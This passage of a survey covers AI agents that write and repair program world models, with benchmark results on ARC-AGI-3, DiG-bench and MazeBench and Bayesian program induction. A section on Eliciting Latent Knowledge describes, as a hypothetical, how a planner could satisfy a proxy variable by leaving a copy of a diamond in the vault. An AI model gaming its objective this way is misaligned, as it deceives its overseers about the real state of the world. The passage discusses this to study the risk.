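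OPINE-World raised the ARC-AGI-3 score of Anthropic's language model Claude Opus 4.8 from 1.5% to 78.4%. The best other system in the comparison reached 63.7%. The score compares the number of actions the agent takes with the number a human takes, and gives later levels more weight. OPINE-World completed 20 of the 25 games, though a single game could use up to two billion tokens. The increase reflects the whole system, including the planner and the checks. Removing only the belief state lowered the score by 20.2 points and reduced the number of completed games to 12. The largest drops came in games where the agent, without the belief state, never discovered a mechanic it needed. In one of them, it kept rearranging familiar pieces in new ways without reward. In another game, though, the belief state led the agent to investigate something unrelated to the goal.

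The choice of objects also affects how the rules should be organised. Courtis and colleagues' comparison of code layouts gave these averages:

| Layout | Correct on unseen transitions | Lines changed: doors slide differently | Lines changed: new level | Lines changed: slower timer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate rules for a type only where the counts support them | 83.9% | 5 | 108 | 100 |
| One function | 73.2% | 314 | 116 | 164 |
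| A class for every type | 64.4% | 230 | 146 | 145 |

The flexible layout made local repairs very easy but had little advantage when a new level introduced new objects. Strict classes did worst, partly because the language model sometimes settled on object types too early, and wrong types were hard to undo. Accuracy varied a lot across the five runs of each layout, so the ranking of the layouts is tentative. The accuracy figures also measure only the rules, because the evaluation supplied the true state before each prediction.

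### A correct rule with the wrong variables

Blinking ghosts, misplaced discs and mixed counts all produce some detectable sign of error, but a variable can also have the wrong meaning while every prediction is correct. *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2025) reviews this problem for systems in which a neural network sets the variables and a logical rule determines the conclusion from them.

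Say a car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and its network is trained only on whether stopping was right. If the network sets `red_light` to true whenever a pedestrian appears, the car still stops correctly, so training doesn't correct the mistake. Marconato and colleagues call this a reasoning shortcut. *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) formally defines it as a case where the variables fit the training data as well as possible but don't match the true concepts.

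More training data does not necessarily help a network learn the intended variables. Let *f* be the network that turns an image *x* into variables, and β the rule that turns variables into a decision. Training compares only the decision, β(*f*(*x*)), with the label. If β gives the same decision for two different settings of the variables, a sufficiently flexible *f* can output either one and fit the data equally well. For example, three binary variables for a green light, a red light and a pedestrian have eight possible settings. Only one of them allows the car to go, so the label "stop" is consistent with the other seven.

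The mistake becomes dangerous when the rule changes. An ambulance, for example, is allowed to cross a red light in an emergency. If it uses the same network, it may drive at a pedestrian because the network reports the pedestrian as a red light. Formal verification has the same weakness, because a proof that the car stops whenever `pedestrian` is true doesn't protect a pedestrian when the network sets that variable to false.

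Some rules fix what the variables mean. Suppose a network reads two handwritten bits, using the same function for each, and is trained only on whether they differ. It can read every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 and still answer correctly every time. If it is trained on their sum instead, the swap fails, because two zeros would then add up to 2. Whether a variable can take on the wrong meaning depends on the rule and on which cases the data include, and people can often check this before training. They can also label the variables directly, by marking the pedestrians in the images. This is expensive, and finding an effective remedy that needs little labelling is still an open problem, according to Marconato and colleagues.

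### The diamond behind the detector

Now give the vault from *Eliciting latent knowledge* a readable rule:

```python
diamond_present = detector(camera_frame) > 0.5

def next_present(diamond_present, thief_inside, case_locked):
    taken = thief_inside and not case_locked
    return diamond_present and not taken
```

The diamond stays where it is unless a thief is inside and the case is unlocked. Anyone can check all eight combinations by hand. But `detector` is a neural network that learned from labelled camera frames, and at least two meanings of `diamond_present` fit ordinary frames:

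| Situation | A diamond is in the case | It looks like a diamond on camera |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary day | Yes | Yes |
| Empty case | No | No |
| Good copy in the case | No | Yes |

Training frames from the first two situations don't determine which meaning the detector learns. This is the same choice as between the direct translator and the human simulator, but for a single variable. Redrawing the scene from code exposes missing objects and wrong counts, but it doesn't help here because the copy gives the same drawing.

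Checks meant to improve the program can make it worse. Suppose a thief swaps the diamond for a copy. The rule correctly predicts that `diamond_present` will be false, but the detector sets it to true. A repair procedure that assumes the detector is correct treats this as an error in the rule, and may add a line that keeps `diamond_present` true if someone leaves a copy. The program then fits every observation, but `diamond_present` now describes whether the picture shows something that looks like the diamond. A planner with the goal of keeping `diamond_present` true could then choose to leave a copy in the case.

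So the ontology mismatch has moved from the transition model into the perception front end. This is some progress, because a person reading the repaired program can notice the odd line in which a theft leaves the diamond present, which they couldn't do with a neural predictor. The doubt also concerns a few named variables instead of billions of weights. But Christiano and colleagues imagined a network that tracked the theft somewhere in its computation. A detector that looks only at the latest frame may not track the theft at all, in which case there is no hidden knowledge to elicit.

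### Ways to pin the variable down

One reply is to add sensors, such as a scale under the diamond and a second camera, but these protect much better against accidents than against deception. If each of the three instruments were fooled in 1% of cases, independently of the others, all three would be fooled together only once in a million cases. The failures are not independent, though, because a copy with the right weight and appearance fools all three at once. A planner that searches through enough plans may find ones that have this effect.

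Tying the variable to interventions is more promising, because an intervention can supply information that the frames lack. Diamond conducts heat far better than glass, so touching the stone with a warm probe tells the two apart. Someone might try this on ten stones that the detector accepts and find that six cool the probe quickly and four slowly. Under OPINE-World's rule, these mixed outcomes mean that a distinction is missing. The same applies to the ambulance, because it has a rule that treats pedestrians and red lights differently. But the method finds only the distinctions that somebody tests. Moissanite, a synthetic gem, conducts heat well enough to pass many diamond testers. Courtis and colleagues also concede that agreement with past observations guarantees nothing about states the agent hasn't visited, and an elaborate theft is likely to be such a state.

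A detector can also be small enough to read, like the colour filters in OCAtari. For the vault, it might look for a bright patch of at least 200 pixels in the middle of the case. Anyone reading the code could see that `diamond_present` means "bright patch" and should be renamed, but the variable would still track the patch rather than the diamond. Such a detector would also need frequent repairs in a real room, where the light changes, since detectors for Atari games needed hand-made fixes even though the games' colours stay the same.

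Unlike any of these, memory can help the program follow the diamond from frame to frame. OPINE-World's extraction function, for example, receives the previous state. If the thief puts the diamond in a bag, the program can keep `diamond_present` false even when a similar object appears in the case. This works only if the camera captures the swap and the program gives its record priority over the latest frame. If the thief makes a perfect swap in the dark, the frames are the same as on a night when nothing happened, so no function of those frames can distinguish the two nights.

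## Writing and repairing the program with a language model

An agent in an unfamiliar environment has to infer the rules from what it observes, because nobody can write them down in advance. Program induction does this by searching for a program that reproduces the observed examples. Older systems usually searched within a small special-purpose language, because Python allows far too many programs to try one by one. A language model makes Python practical by proposing plausible programs from the start. The first proposal usually contains mistakes, and most of the work goes into repairing it.

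Counterexample-guided repair, the usual method, is older than language models. *Schema* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) traces it to 2006 research on program synthesis. One component proposes a program that fits the examples so far. Another checks the program against a specification and returns a counterexample, a case the program gets wrong. The counterexample joins the examples, so the next program has to handle it too. A world model has no specification, only a record of past observations, so repair means revising the program whenever an observation contradicts it and keeping all earlier observations as tests.

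### One repair on a small game

Suppose a player walks along a row of numbered cells. Each step costs one unit of energy, and the player loses if the energy reaches zero before the goal in cell 8. Cell 3 contains a refuelling station. The agent doesn't yet know how the station works, so it tries a few moves and records the transitions:

| | Before | Move | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cell 1, energy 4 | right | cell 2, energy 3 |
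| 2 | cell 2, energy 3 | right | cell 3, energy 6 |
| 3 | cell 3, energy 6 | right | cell 4, energy 5 |

A language model reads the record and proposes this program:

```python
def step(s, move):
    x = s["x"] + {"left": -1, "right": 1}[move]
    energy = s["energy"] - 1
    if x == 3:
        energy = 6
    return {"x": x, "energy": energy}
```

The harness, the software that gives a language model its observations, tools and memory, now replays the history by running the program on each recorded move and comparing the prediction with what happened. All three transitions match. The player then steps left from cell 4, back onto the station. The program predicts an energy of 6, but the game shows 4. The harness returns a score of three correct transitions out of four, along with the predicted and observed results for the fourth.

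The quickest fix is to delete the two lines about the station. This explains the fourth transition but breaks the second, where the energy did rise to 6. A test on the newest observation alone would have missed the damage. After a second report, the language model tries the idea that the station works only once:

```python
def step(s, move):
    x = s["x"] + {"left": -1, "right": 1}[move]
    energy, used = s["energy"] - 1, s["used"]
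    if x == 3 and not used:
        energy, used = 6, True
    return {"x": x, "energy": energy, "used": used}
```

This version reproduces all four transitions. The variable `used` isn't in any of the observations, so the harness has to start each replay from the beginning, with `used` set to false, and carry its value forward.

The repair changes what a planner will do. The player is in cell 3 with an energy of 4, five steps from the goal. With the old program, a planner would find a route that steps left, returns to cell 3 for more fuel and then goes right five times. In the real game, the player would run out of energy in cell 5 on that route. With the new program, the planner finds no route from this state. But if the agent resets the level, the player can reach the goal by going right seven times, with one unit of energy left.

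The harness carries out those seven steps one at a time and compares each result with the prediction. If cell 6 contains an unknown wall, the player stops in cell 5, and the harness cancels the rest of the plan. It then adds the failed step to the history as another test, and the repair starts again.

### Deciding which program to repair

When a language model produces several faulty programs, the system has to choose whether to keep repairing the best one or try another. Two systems from 2024, now mainly of historical interest, used explicit search procedures to make this choice.

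Tang, Key and Ellis (2024), in *WorldCoder, a Model-Based LLM Agent*, treated the choice like a row of slot machines with unknown odds. Each program is a machine, and playing it means asking GPT-4 for a repair. If a program reproduces a share *h* of the recorded transitions, WorldCoder's initial belief about its chance of leading to a perfect program is

Beta(1 + 5*h*, 1 + 5(1 − *h*)).

WorldCoder chooses which program to repair by drawing a random value from each program's Beta distribution and taking the program with the highest draw. A program that gets 60% right starts at Beta(4, 3), with a mean of 0.57, and one that gets 40% right starts at Beta(3, 4), with a mean of 0.43. Each failed repair adds 1 to the second number, so three failures move the stronger program to Beta(4, 6) and lower its mean to 0.40. The weaker program gets an occasional turn from the start, and more turns as repairs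 of the stronger one fail. The search stops after at most 50 repairs.

WorldCoder also requires optimism about reward, meaning that a program must both fit the data and predict that some sequence of actions leads to a reward. Suppose the goal is to open a door with a key, and the agent has never received a reward. WorldCoder may write a program in which touching the key earns one. That may be false, but the planner will send the agent to the key, and the attempt produces useful observations. This is a sensible way to explore a game that restarts after a failure, but a poor one where a failed attempt does permanent damage, because the program predicts the reward only to give the agent something to try.

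WorldCoder needed far less experience than deep reinforcement learning, which took over a million steps to learn Sokoban with two boxes. Once it has a working program, it needs at most one language-model call to adapt to a new goal in the same environment, whereas many language-model agents make a call for every action. But Tang and colleagues gave it a list of objects and tested it only on worlds with nothing random or hidden.

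*Generating Code World Models with Large Language Models Guided by Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2024), by Dainese, Merler and colleagues, introduced GIF-MCTS, a method that arranges programs in a tree. Each branch is an edit that writes new code, improves a working program or fixes a broken one. Monte Carlo tree search makes more attempts on branches that have led to good programs, but still tries the others. Dainese and colleagues tested GIF-MCTS on 18 environments, where it wrote more accurate models than the methods they compared it with. Zeng and colleagues note that it learns from existing recordings, so it can't run an experiment to settle a doubtful rule.

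A language model can skip much of the discovery when the rules are already written in ordinary language. In *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2026) give a language model a game's rules and some recorded play, and have it write Python functions for the next state, the legal moves and the end of the game. For games with hidden information, such as card games, it also writes functions that estimate what the player can't see. Monte Carlo tree search then chooses moves by simulating them in the program. Over ten games, four of them invented for the test, this method matched or beat Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in nine. Gemini 2.5 Pro is now well behind the best models, and it had to choose its moves without search. The result is good evidence for translating rules into code and searching in it, but it provides little evidence about discovering unwritten rules.

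### Schema

Schema, the system of Zeng and colleagues, has no fixed procedure for choosing programs. It gives a language model a workspace with files and a few tools, and the model decides when to revise the program, test it, search in it or act. The program has to follow one interface:

(predicted observation, new internal state) = P(internal state, observation, action)

The internal state holds hidden values like `used`, as in Tycho. The language model also writes the code that finds the objects, as in OPINE-World.

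In LS20, a game in which the player carries a coloured symbol, the program predicted that the symbol would stay orange, but it turned blue because the player had touched a tile that changes its colour. The replay tool identified this as the only error in 139 transitions. The repaired program predicted all 139 correctly. A search inside the program then visited 795 distinct states and found a 15-step route to the end of the level.

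The language model chooses the goal of each search, which can be to finish the level or to reach a situation that would test an uncertain rule. It can use standard search methods or write its own.

### ARC-AGI-3 and its score

Zeng and colleagues tested Schema mainly on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours. The player has at most seven kinds of action and must work out both the rules and the goal. The benchmark has 25 public games, with 183 levels in total, and another 110 games in two sets that the foundation doesn't release.

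The score compares the agent's action count on each level with that of people who were new to the game. ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public and took the median count among those who finished each level (*OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). If the human median for level *l* is *h* and the agent takes *a* actions, the agent scores (*h*/*a*)² on that level, up to a maximum of 1.15. Level *l* has weight *l*, so the fifth level counts five times as much as the first. Unfinished levels score zero.

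Suppose people need 20, 30 and 40 actions for the three levels of a game, and an agent needs 20, 60 and 32. The agent scores 1 on the first level and 0.25 on the second. On the third it would score 1.56, but the cap reduces this to 1.15. Its score for the game is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1.15) / 6, or 82.5%. If it had given up after the second level, it would have scored 25%. A game's score also can't exceed the weighted share of levels that the agent finished, so no agent can score more than 100%. But an agent that needs more actions than people on some levels can still score 100% if it needs fewer on others.

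| Language model | In its maker's coding tool | In Schema | Games finished with Schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 58.7% | 99.2% | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, maximum effort | 62.3% | 96.7% | 25 of 25 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, extra-high effort | 57.4% | 91.8% | 24 of 25 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45.4% | 86.1% | 22 of 25 |

With Fable 5, Schema used 57% as many actions as the human baseline, and fewer than the baseline on 163 of the 183 levels. The comparison with the coding tools, Claude Code and Codex, is informative because they also let the model keep notes and run Python, so it could have written a world model with them too. Schema adds the interface for the program and the tools for checking and searching it. In the benchmark's basic harness, which has no such tools, the same models scored between 1.2% and 20.2%.

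In July, Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026) had already reported 98.98% in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, using two models. Opus 4.8 played first, Fable 5 replayed every game in which Opus scored below 80, and the higher score counted. The September results use one model throughout.

### Which parts of Schema matter

Zeng and colleagues removed one part of Schema at a time to find out where the gain comes from. They used Opus 4.8 on the ten games that take people the most actions, with a limit of 2,000 actions per game.

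| Version | Score |
|---|---|
| Full system | 72.9% |
| No replay of the history | 62.3% |
| No search inside the program | 59.2% |
| Prose notes in place of the program | 58.8% |
| No check of predictions during play | 52.4% |

The differences are large, but so is the variation between runs. In the main test, the full system with the same model averaged 84.8% on these ten games, 12 points more than here. The action limit can't explain the gap, because in the main test Schema finished its last completed level in each of these games within 956 actions. Since two runs of the same system differed by about 12 points, the order of the four reduced versions could easily change in another run. All four scored at least ten points below the full system, which is better evidence that the parts help.

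The version with a program but no checks during play scored lower than the version with no program. The difference may be chance, but a plausible reason is that a plan from a faulty program can be long, and without checks the agent carries it out to the end. In LS20, the unchecked version's program wrongly treated refuelling stations as reusable, and the agent committed to a plan of 43 actions. The station vanished when the player left it on the first action, but the agent made the other 42 moves anyway, returned to where the station had been and ran out of energy. Over the ten games, 58% of the unchecked version's actions came after a wrong prediction in the same plan.

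Replaying the history guards against revisions that break what the program already got right. In AR25, a game with mirrors, the version without replay revised its rule for working out which piece the player had selected. The new rule helped on the third level, but it reduced the number of transitions the program got right on the first level from all 16 to one. With replay, Schema's final program for this game reproduced 267 of 268 transitions.

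The system also needs a search procedure to plan efficiently, even when its program is correct. On the fifth level of LS20, the version without search started with a program that had passed all 252 checks, but the language model had to work out the routes itself and needed 233 actions, compared with 65 for the full system. The player must meet a moving marker at the right moment on this level, which is easy for a search procedure but awkward to work out in words.

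Programs beat prose notes by the most on the fifth level of CN04, a puzzle about fitting pieces together in which one piece grows during play. The full system listed the possible arrangements in code and finished in 279 actions, while the version with prose notes kept revisiting how the connectors worked and needed 1,219. Zeng and colleagues chose these cases to illustrate how each part of the system helps, so the gaps aren't typical.

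### Hidden rules in text games

DiG-bench has 70 text games in which the player has few lives and must discover the rules. Zeng and colleagues used the 21 public games and a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

In one of these games, P-3, the player submits strings of the letters a to d and learns whether they satisfy a hidden rule. A quiz follows, and each wrong answer costs a life. On the third level, the string "a" was accepted, and Schema wrote a program that accepts every string ending in a. The game then rejected "ba", so Schema added that the string must also start with a. This failed when the game accepted "ac". Schema's third rule was

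```python
s.count('a') > s.count('b')
```

It tested this rule on strings chosen to show whether the order of the letters or their number mattered. The game accepted "baa", which has the same letters as "aba" in a different order, and rejected "abba", which has as many b's as a's. The program now reproduced all 107 transitions that the replay tool could check, including those from earlier levels. Schema then answered all eight quiz questions correctly. In three runs without Schema, the same model at the same effort never got past the fifth level of this game.

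Over three runs of the 21 games, the average number of wins was:

| Reasoning effort | Basic harness | Schema |
|---|---|---|
| Medium | 8.7 | 19.3 |
| High | 15.0 | 19.7 |
| Maximum | 18.0 | 20.3 |

Schema won all 21 games in its best run at maximum effort. Its advantage shrinks from more than ten games to about two as the model reasons for longer, so longer reasoning can provide much of the program's benefit. But longer reasoning is expensive, and across the three effort levels of one set of runs, Schema cost about $3.40 per completed level, compared with $4.00 for the basic harness. Its costs were higher on early levels, where it was writing the program, and lower on late ones.

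### A long exploration

MazeBench tests whether a program stays useful over tens of thousands of actions. It is a three-dimensional world of 256 connected rooms with 100 gems to collect and puzzles involving lifts, bridges and ice. In a 36-hour run, Schema with GPT-6 Astra collected 33 gems and visited 139 rooms. The median among the 50 best human players was 29 gems and 137 rooms, although the very best players collected 80 gems. After 20,673 actions, Schema had collected 30 gems and visited 133 rooms, while the same model in Codex had collected 23 gems and visited 113 rooms.

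The clearest sign of lasting knowledge is Schema's rule that a player on ice slides until something blocks the way or the ice ends. Schema added this rule to its program after about 2,600 actions and tested it with nine more moves. Nearly 25,000 actions later, it entered another icy room and added the new layout without changing any of the program's 58 existing functions and classes. A search found a route of 38 actions to the gem, and every prediction on the way was correct. Between the two rooms, the harness had replaced the language model's older context with a summary at least 35 times, so the model could hardly have relied on remembering the first room.

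After about 20,000 actions, Schema's program had 2,012 lines of code, while a version of Schema with prose notes had 6,133 lines of notes. The program stayed shorter because one movement function can serve many rooms. A person can also run the program, for example to see where a slide from a given tile ends. A person reading the notes has to find the relevant entries and guess which ones are still valid. The comparison uses only one run of each version. Schema's workspace also contains notes, so the program doesn't include everything the agent has written down.

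### The newest models do well without a program

By late 2026, the best language models no longer needed a program to get a near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3. ARC Prize reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 in May (*Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, 2026) and 100% for GPT-6.2 in November (*Results*). These scores are for held-out games, and neither of ARC Prize's two main setups lets the model run code. In the standard setup, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write. The other setup, the provider adapter, also preserves the model's internal reasoning from one move to the next. The table's standard-setup figures come from ARC Prize for GPT-6 Astra and from Faisal (*ARC Prize 2026*, 2026) for the other models.

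| Language model | Standard setup | Best listed result |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

Much of what earlier models lacked was therefore memory. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives the same explanation for GPT-5.6 Sol, whose score tripled when it could keep its reasoning and summarise old context. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that the official harness had been discarding that reasoning after every action. A program file is also a form of memory, and people can read it, unlike the reasoning that the provider adapter preserves.

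GPT-6 Astra's visible notes are partly readable, but nobody can run or replay them. ARC Prize found that the model invents a compact notation for each game, with entries such as "retract10 to2" for shortening one of the moving parts. When ARC Prize gave the model a place to run code, it wrote programs without being told to. For a maze game with guards, it wrote separate files for navigation, combat and moving patrols, and another that compared its predictions with what it observed, which is most of the repair loop. Marcus (2026), in *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, welcomes these symbolic models but points out that nobody outside OpenAI knows how robust the model's ability to build them is.

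Systems that write programs have very mixed results on the 25 public games, so writing a program doesn't guarantee success. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* lists Tycho at 100% and a coding agent called baseline1 at 99.0%, for a total cost of $400. DreamTeam, which has six agents revise a shared program, scored 38.1% at a cost of $18,000, and another system that writes its rules as Python files scored 19.8%. The systems use different language models, so these scores don't show which design is best.

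Extra tools don't always help. In mid-2026, Tufa Labs led a competition for small models with an entry that played by writing and running Python. The team told ARC Prize (2026) that hand-built tools had made the model worse. Schema's ablations suggest that extra tools do help, but they used a much stronger model.

Zeng and colleagues didn't test the newest models on ARC-AGI-3, so there is no direct comparison of GPT-6.2 or Fable 5.2 with and without Schema. Agents no longer fail at these games without a program, so that is no longer a reason to use one. But using a readable program reduces performance little, if at all, since an older model scored 99.2% with Schema. It may also be cheaper, since GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% run cost about $19,000 and the Schema run cost $400, though the Astra run covered a different and larger set of games.

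### Small grids with fixed rules

The high scores are unlikely to come from memorised solutions. The models in Schema's ARC-AGI-3 tests were trained on data from before the games came out, and DiG-bench and MazeBench appeared after GPT-6 Astra's cutoff. But the people who build a harness can study the public games, and a model's training data may include puzzles in the same general style. The Decoder describes a private set of puzzle games on which Claude Opus 5 improved much less over Opus 4.8 than it had on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 did worse than Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in an unusual way.

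The format of the games also suits the repair loop, because each cell has one of 16 colours. A prediction is therefore either right or wrong, and a replay can show exactly where it fails. No program will predict every pixel from a real camera, so somebody has to choose an error tolerance that is loose enough not to stop every plan but strict enough to catch wrong rules.

Fixed rules matter even more, because the harness can't distinguish a random event from a mistake in the program. For example, pushes on the box from the first section fail one time in ten. The best deterministic program would always predict that a push succeeds, but a plan of 43 pushes would finish without a mismatch only about 1% of the time. After each mismatch, the language model might add a false rule such as "the seventh push fails", and the revised program would pass the replay. A probabilistic program avoids this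 only if the harness also stops requiring exact predictions and instead tests whether the observations were reasonably likely under the program.

The evidence for repair is weaker in Atari games, which have moving enemies and some random events. In *Mind-Studio* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a language model writes a complete simulator from selected transitions and a file that describes the walls and controls. In Montezuma's Revenge, the program predicted the player's exact position eight frames after the planner's chosen action in 48.7% of cases, compared with 0.3% for PoE-World, which was running with a planner other than its own. Dong and colleagues also tried returning the failures to the language model and asking it to rewrite the program. The gains varied between language models and didn't justify the extra time, so they used the first round of programs in all their planning tests.

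## Choosing between programs that fit the same few examples

Counterexample-guided repair stops when a program reproduces every recorded transition, but several different programs may do so. In the refuelling game, the language model concluded that the station works only once. At least two other rules fit the same record, and they predict something different for a third visit:

| Rule for the station | First visit: moving right, energy 2 on arrival | Second visit: moving left, energy 4 on arrival | Third visit: moving right, energy 2 on arrival |
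|---|---|---|---|
| Works only once | Refuels | Does nothing | Does nothing |
| Works only for a player moving right | Refuels | Does nothing | Refuels |
| Works only if energy is below 3 | Refuels | Does nothing | Refuels |

The player is in cell 3 with an energy of 4, too little to reach the goal. If the station works only once, the level is lost. Under either of the other rules, the player can step left, come back for a full tank and walk to the goal. Trying this wastes only a few moves if it fails, since the player would have to reset the level anyway. But an agent that keeps only the first program to pass the replay has no reason to try it.

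Bayes' rule ranks the candidates by multiplying two numbers:

P(program | data) ∝ P(program) × P(data | program)

The prior, P(program), is the program's probability before any data arrive. The likelihood, P(data | program), is the probability the program assigns to the data. All three station rules predict the recorded transitions with certainty, so each has a likelihood of 1 and only the prior can separate them. Suppose the priors are 60%, 10% and 30%. The rules' probabilities stay at these values until the third visit. If the station then refuels the player, the first rule's probability drops to zero and the other two rise to 25% and 75%.

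The likelihood matters more when programs give probabilities. Unlike the coverage score of Curtis and colleagues, it penalises vague predictions. A program that spreads its probability evenly over three outcomes at each step has a likelihood of 1/81 after four steps, compared with 1 for a program that gave all four correct outcomes probability 1.

### The number game

In the number game, a player sees a few numbers from 1 to 100 that satisfy a secret rule and judges which others in that range do. Suppose the examples are 16, 8, 2 and 64. They are all even, but four random even numbers would rarely all be powers of two.

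If the examples are random draws from the numbers that satisfy the rule, a rule with *n* members gives each example a probability of 1/*n*. Smaller sets that still contain all the examples therefore have higher likelihoods, and the advantage multiplies with each example. This is the size principle. The table compares each rule's likelihood with that of "even numbers":

| Rule | Members | After 16 | After 16, 8, 2 and 64 |
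|---|---|---|---|
| Even numbers to 100 | 50 | 1 | 1 |
| All numbers from 2 to 64 | 63 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| Powers of two from 2 to 64 | 6 | 8.3 | 4,800 |
| The same powers of two, without 32 | 5 | 10 | 10,000 |

After four examples, the likelihood ratio favors "powers of two" over "even numbers" by (50/6)⁴, or about 4,800 to 1, so "even numbers" would need a prior about 4,800 times as high to be equally probable.

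The last row shows why the prior is still necessary. Leaving out 32 doubles the likelihood, yet few people would guess that rule. The prior has to make arbitrary exceptions improbable, but it shouldn't rule them out. After 40 draws without a 32, the likelihood would favour the exception by nearly 1,500 to 1.

A teaching page by the Gureckis Lab sets up the full calculation with 34 mathematical rules and all 5,050 intervals, such as "10 to 20". The mathematical rules split two thirds of the prior probability equally, and the intervals share the rest, with more going to those about ten numbers wide. People chose all these values by hand.

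Twenty people played the game, according to lecture slides on MIT OpenCourseWare (2004). After seeing only 16, they gave graded answers for many numbers. After 16, 8, 2 and 64, they accepted the powers of two and rejected the rest. After 16, 23, 19 and 20, they accepted numbers near 20. Bayes' rule explains these answers without separate mental systems for similarity and rules. A player who averages over all the rules, weighted by their probabilities, will be unsure after one example because many rules still have some weight. If the only candidate rules are "even numbers" and "powers of two", with equal priors, the probability that 20 belongs falls from 11% after 16 to 0.02% after 16, 8, 2 and 64.

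The size principle applies only if the examples are random members of the set. In the hidden-string game from DiG-bench, the player chose the strings, so every rule that agreed with the game's answers had a likelihood of 1, however many strings it accepted.

### Priors that people write by hand

Cognitive scientists have used the same reasoning to explain how people learn so much from a few examples. They treat a concept, or an intuitive theory of how things behave, as a program that the learner infers. Their models differ most in where the prior comes from.

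Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) wrote nearly all of their model by hand. *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* proposes that people judge physical scenes with an "intuitive physics engine", a rough mental version of the software that moves objects in video games. In one experiment, people predicted whether a tower of blocks would fall, and in which direction. In another, they judged whether knocking a table would send more red or more green blocks over the edge. The model shifts the blocks slightly at random to represent imperfect eyesight, simulates what happens next, and repeats this many times. If the tower falls in seven runs out of ten, the model estimates a 70% chance that it will fall.

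This model fitted people's answers in five tasks and reproduced several illusions, but it doesn't choose between theories of physics. As *Life and Understanding* points out, the laws of motion come from an existing software library, the Open Dynamics Engine. Only the details of the scene are uncertain.

In theory-based reinforcement learning, by contrast, the agent has to work out the rules. *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning* (Tsividis, Loula and colleagues, 2021) presents EMPA, an agent that writes a description of each video game in the Video Game Description Language (VGDL). A description states how each type of object moves, what happens when two types touch, and what ends the game. With ten types of object, there are more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions. EMPA gives them all the same prior, so it compares them only by likelihood.

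This prior gives zero probability to any rule that the language can't express, so it is less neutral than it sounds. In EMPA's version of VGDL, objects affect each other only on contact, and the conditions on a rule can refer only to how much of something the player has. The effect of a refuelling station could depend on the player's energy, but not on the player's direction of travel. Limiting interactions to contact also makes exploration easier. EMPA plans routes that bring together types of objects that haven't yet touched, because these contacts reveal the most about the rules.

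Tsividis and colleagues compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 games, measuring efficiency as the share of levels completed times the number of levels completed per step. Every object appeared as a plain coloured square, so players couldn't tell what it did from its appearance. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 games. Double DQN, a deep-learning agent without a world model, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games and more than 10,000 times less efficient on 22. In Bait, where the player pushes boxes into holes to reach a key, EMPA finished all five levels in under 1,000 steps. Double DQN took 250,000 steps to finish two levels and hadn't finished the others after a million.

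Double DQN started with no knowledge of games, so the gap mostly reflects EMPA's built-in knowledge, as Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge. EMPA also received a list of objects instead of pixels. But the right language wasn't enough by itself. When Tsividis and colleagues replaced EMPA's exploration with random moves, or removed parts of its planner, it failed about as often as Double DQN.

### Priors learned from earlier tasks

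A system can also learn part of its prior. In *Human-level concept learning through probabilistic program induction*, Lake, Salakhutdinov and Tenenbaum (2015) represented each handwritten character as a program for drawing it. The program sets the number of strokes, builds each stroke from short pen movements, and places it relative to the earlier strokes. Each run draws a slightly different copy of the character by varying the movements, size and position. People designed this general scheme, but the model learned its library of pen movements, and how common each one is, from 30 alphabets.

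In the main test, people and models saw one example of an unfamiliar character and had to find the same character among 20 in someone else's handwriting. The Bayesian program learning model first finds a few probable drawing programs for the example, then tests how well they explain each candidate. Lake and colleagues repeated the test with two smaller training sets of five alphabets each.

| | Errors, trained on 30 alphabets | Errors, trained on five alphabets |
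|---|---|---|
| People | 4.5% | |
| Bayesian program learning | 3.3% | 4.3% and 4.0% |
| The same, but with a single stroke per character | 14.0% | |
| Siamese network, designed for this task | 8.0% | |
| Standard convolutional network | 13.5% | 24.0% and 22.3% |

The networks date from 2015, so the table doesn't show what neural networks can do now. The last column shows that the program's structure made up for most of the missing training data. The model's own drawings were also convincing. Judges compared new copies of a character drawn by people and by the model, and they identified the model's 52% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. This rose to 59% when they watched videos of the drawing process, and to 71% when Lake and colleagues scrambled what the model had learned about the order and direction of strokes.

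*DreamCoder* (2020) describes a system, tested in eight domains, that extends its own programming language. While "awake", DreamCoder searches for programs that solve a set of tasks. It then alternates between two kinds of "sleep". In one, it finds code that its solutions share and adds it to a library as new functions. In the other, it generates programs from the current library and trains a neural network on them to predict which functions a new task will need.

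Adding a routine to the library changes the prior over programs. Suppose a language has 16 equally probable instructions. Each takes 4 bits, so a routine of eight instructions has a description length of 32 bits and a prior of 2⁻³², or about one in 4.3 billion. If the routine joins the library as a seventeenth instruction, it takes just over 4 bits, and its prior rises to one in 17. Programs that don't use it become slightly less probable, because every choice is now among 17 instructions. Routines that were useful in earlier tasks therefore make the programs that use them shorter and more probable in later tasks.

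### Priors from human text

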